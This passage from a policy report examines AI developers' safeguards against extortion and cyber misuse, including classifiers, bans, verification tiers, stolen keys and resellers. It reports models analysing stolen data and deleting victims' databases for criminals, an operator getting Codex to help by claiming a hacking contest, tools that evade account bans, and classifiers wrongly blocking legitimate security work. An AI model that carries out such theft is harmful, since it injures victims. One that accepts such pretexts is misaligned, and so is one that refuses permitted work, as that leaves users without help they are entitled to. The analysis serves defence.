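Anthropic banned the GTG-2002 accounts, started work on the classifier and shared technical indicators with partners. Anthropic hasn't said whether the classifier is designed to detect ransom notes, break-ins or both, and it hasn't published any results.

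Anthropic (2025) added a section to its usage policy, effective 15 September 2025, that lists forbidden attacks on computers and networks. Anthropic cited its March 2025 threat report as a reason, so the change probably wasn't a response to GTG-2002.

Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026 Anthropic's most capable models had real-time safeguards that detect and block ransomware development and mass data theft. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions on riskier "dual-use" work, which both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic is also developing ways to detect an agent carrying out many steps of an attack on its own. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous user in their study, the Chinese state-sponsored group, had used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out for how it had Claude Code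 chain those techniques together, which a check on single requests could easily miss.

In a post about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gives a more detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should stop. It includes ransomware, encryption for extortion, malware and moving stolen data off its owner's machines. For Fable 5, the list also covers high-risk dual-use work such as penetration testing, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known defenders.

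Writing a ransom note isn't on the list of activities these classifiers cover. Anthropic excludes general financial crime, as well as fraud and scams with no malware or "other cyber context". Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects, but Anthropic doesn't specify which. An operation like GTG-2002 should therefore be blocked while it is breaking in or copying files. A criminal who already has the files and asks only for a ransom amount and a note would face other safeguards, about which Anthropic has published less.

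Gambit's ransomware case raises doubts about how widely the new blocks applied. Weeks after Guru and colleagues described them, the operator had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make compressed copies of two databases, move one to the operator's machine and delete it from the victim's server. An undated earlier version of Anthropic's help page lists Sonnet models among those covered. Either the blocks did not yet cover Sonnet 4.6, or they missed this theft, perhaps because copying two databases looks much like routine maintenance.

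In an approval letter reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic told a verified customer that ransomware development and mass data theft would stay blocked. In October 2026 Anthropic split its verification scheme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out checks on the applicant's identity and work, with stricter security requirements for higher tiers. Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier. For the highest tier, Anthropic and the US government review each new organisation together.

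Anthropic's September 2026 report found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, and Anthropic credits safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. But there are other possible explanations:

- Anthropic can count only the misuse it finds. A criminal who fooled the classifiers might also have escaped the investigators.
- The models had little time to attract criminals. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and in June Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before a wider release.
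- Criminals may not have needed them. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models were good enough for every cyber case in the report.

Outside records can't settle the question either. By 17 November, the public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 reported attacks that involved or may have involved AI. Nobody had named the model in 170 of them. The tracker warns that its counts show what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened".

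A better test would compare how often people attempt similar crimes on Fable and on the older models, and how often those attempts succeed. Anthropic would need to publish the blocked attempts as well as the successful ones.

### OpenAI's and Google's safeguards and rules

OpenAI says it follows a similar process of investigating misuse, banning accounts and sharing what it learns. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That total includes propaganda, scams and hacking, and the report gives no separate figure for extortion.

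Google says it protects its Gemini models with classifiers, protections within the model and the closure of malicious accounts. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, adds that investigators' findings can lead to changes in both the classifiers and the model. Neither company appears to have announced a safeguard aimed specifically at extortion demands.

The developers' rules differ mostly in wording. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists extortion in the same line as fraud, scams and phishing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) rely on broader bans.

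| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names extortion | Yes | No | No |
| Broader bans that would cover it | Intimidation, illegal activity | Threats, intimidation, illicit activity | Intimidation, illegal activity |
| Names sextortion | For minors | For minors | No |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Bans making, sharing or threatening to share them | Bans the content | Bans content that facilitates them |

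An extortionist would break all three sets of rules, so the missing word probably makes little difference to whether a company can ban someone. It could matter more for counting cases, because a company that records extortion under intimidation, fraud or hacking, depending on which its reviewers notice first, will struggle to tell how many extortion cases it has had.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting rules treat threats against adults and children differently. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse to NCMEC, and Anthropic alerts the authorities when it finds a child at imminent risk of sexual exploitation. Neither company makes a similar commitment for an adult whose former partner is threatening to release pictures, although their policies don't prevent them from reporting it.

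### Stolen keys, resellers and other models

The model's refusals and classifiers still apply to every request made with a stolen API key, but monitoring and bans become less effective. GTG-50029's software switched between stolen keys and mixed the hacktivist's requests with those of the keys' owners. To ban such a user, a developer may have to cut off an innocent customer, and the user can then switch to another stolen key.

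Keys are also easy to collect in bulk. Help Net Security describes Zerofot, an operation that searched the internet for files exposed by mistake and tested any credentials it found. It gathered 2,975 working keys between 5 April and 23 May 2026, including keys for AI services. The operator built the main tool with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, telling Codex that the work was for a hacking competition.

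Keys belonging to verified security firms could be especially valuable to thieves because those firms face fewer blocks. Anthropic is requiring Defense Access customers to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days. If the ShinyHunters affiliate had stolen one of these keys, it would have worked for at most a week instead of three. Anthropic also normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain data to look for misuse. But some organisations with an existing exemption can take part without retention, which leaves less evidence if someone breaks into their accounts.

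Other criminals rent access to AI models through underground services. One such service, Xanthorox, advertised its own AI but relied on commercial models, according to TechAfrica News's (2026) summary of Google's research. Its customers may have wrongly believed they had escaped the big developers' safeguards.

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. A criminal who says Claude wrote a ransom note may therefore be honestly mistaken.

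Google found state-linked Chinese groups using or trying to use tools that get around bans on a larger scale. One public script automatically registers premium AI accounts, gets past bot checks and then cancels the subscriptions. Another tool pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts for several people to share. Google doesn't link either tool to extortion, but extortionists could use them too. Google suggests that AI companies look for network traffic typical of such services.

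Anthropic now forbids unauthorised resale of access to its models, and OpenAI now requires approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models. These rules should discourage legitimate businesses from selling access carelessly, but they are unlikely to deter resellers who use stolen keys, because those resellers are already breaking the law.

A criminal who can't get past one model's safeguards can use another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people it bans may use different models at different points in their work. They could use a stricter model for ordinary data analysis and one with weaker safeguards to write the threat. With an open-weight model, a criminal can keep all of the work private, and the New York University experiment showed that a small open-weight model could write a ransom note. Developers can decide how much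 refusal training to give an open-weight model before they release it, but they can't ban its users or stop others from removing that training.

### What refusing a ransom note achieves

There's a good case that refusing to write extortion demands achieves little. Criminals already have working templates, free models and sextortion scripts that have frightened many people, so a refusal may delay them only by the few minutes it takes to find a template. The experts who estimated AI's effect on ransomware thought the victim's finances and backups mattered much more than the message. Nimmo and colleagues say that, across AI misuse in general, criminals add AI to old methods to work faster and don't gain new ways to attack.

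Some extortionists need more help from the model than others. Unit 42 wrote that the model had "supplied the coherence" for the low-skilled criminal in the drunken threat video, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A refusal might have ended that attempt or sent the criminal to a search engine. Nobody can tell from one case, but a person who doesn't know how extortion works is probably easier to discourage than an established gang.

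The case for refusal is stronger when the model is reading stolen data or setting a price, because a template can't do either. In GTG-2002, Claude went through victims' accounts to decide what they could pay, and FulcrumSec apparently used a model to work out what its stolen records revealed. In Gambit's ransomware case, the operator asked Claude which of one victim's databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and pointed out the main business database and the store of client documents.

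Anthropic argues that AI reduces the labour and skill needed for an attack but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, which makes previously marginal targets worth attacking. If so, a refusal does the most good when it forces the criminal back to slow manual work. Refusing to analyse thousands of stolen files would then do more good than refusing to write the ransom letter, because reading the files takes a person much longer.

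Help with analysing stolen data is more valuable to a thief than help with writing the demand, and harder to recognise, because ordinary office workers ask the same questions. A model that refused all such questions would be of little use to a business. A request to write the demand is easier to spot, but by then the thief usually has the data and has often finished analysing it.

Detecting a ransom demand is more useful as a warning than as a way to stop the crime, because the data has already been stolen. If a classifier had flagged the first GTG-2002 ransom note and a reviewer had looked at the account within an hour, Anthropic couldn't have undone that theft, but it might have prevented later ones and warned the victim before the deadline. Anthropic hasn't reported how many organisations the operator attacked after writing the first note, so it's impossible to estimate how many a quick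 review would have protected.

A model can refuse a request and still raise an alarm, so that the developer keeps a record and examines what the account did earlier. An immediate refusal gives criminals a reason to take that part of the work elsewhere, and the developer may then see less of the crime. But letting the model write the threat in order to keep watching would be worse, because the developer would be knowingly helping to extort someone.

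An alarm that detects ransom notes would also become less useful as criminals learned to write the notes themselves, as the ShinyHunters affiliates may already have done. Developers therefore need to connect several weaker signs, such as passwords from many unrelated companies, large data transfers and then questions about how much each company could afford to pay.

### Lawful requests that get blocked

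Most published evidence of wrongly blocked requests concerns security work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers block more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic says they still block "a large fraction" of low-risk work, including searches for weaknesses that other tools can already find, but it doesn't publish the percentage.

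Some of the blocks could affect victims of extortion, such as a hospital whose engineer is trying to find out what ransomware has done to its files. The Fable 5 post lists incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works as benign uses that the classifiers aren't meant to stop, but the October page on the verification programme warns that the blocks may interrupt malware analysis. Both statements can be true if the interruptions are mistakes, though a mistaken block would still interrupt the engineer's work.

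Anthropic aims to answer applications to the programme within seven business days, which is longer than the GTG-2002 victims were given to pay. A company would therefore need approval before an attack, or help from a security firm that already had it. Large companies are more likely to have arranged this. Verified users may still run into occasional blocks on legitimate work, according to the letter published by Fintable.

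People who receive threats may also need to show them to a chatbot. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. A filter that reacted to any threatening message would block both a sextortionist and a frightened teenager asking whether the sextortionist was bluffing. To tell them apart, it would need to account for what the user wants done with the message.

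There is much less evidence about demand letters, and no developer appears to have published how often its models refuse to write lawful ones. Claude Fable 5.1's perfect score on Anthropic's test of sensitive but harmless requests is reassuring, but Anthropic doesn't report a separate result for people claiming unpaid wages or a withheld deposit. These people may depend on a chatbot because, unlike their employer or landlord, they can't afford a lawyer.

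When a requested letter is ambiguous, the model could write part of it instead of refusing. For example, it could write the claim for unpaid overtime but leave out a threat to expose an affair. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review legal documents that businesses use Claude to prepare for individuals. The rule exists to protect clients from bad advice, but it could also catch a false claim if the reviewer asks for payslips and discovers that the client never worked for the employer.
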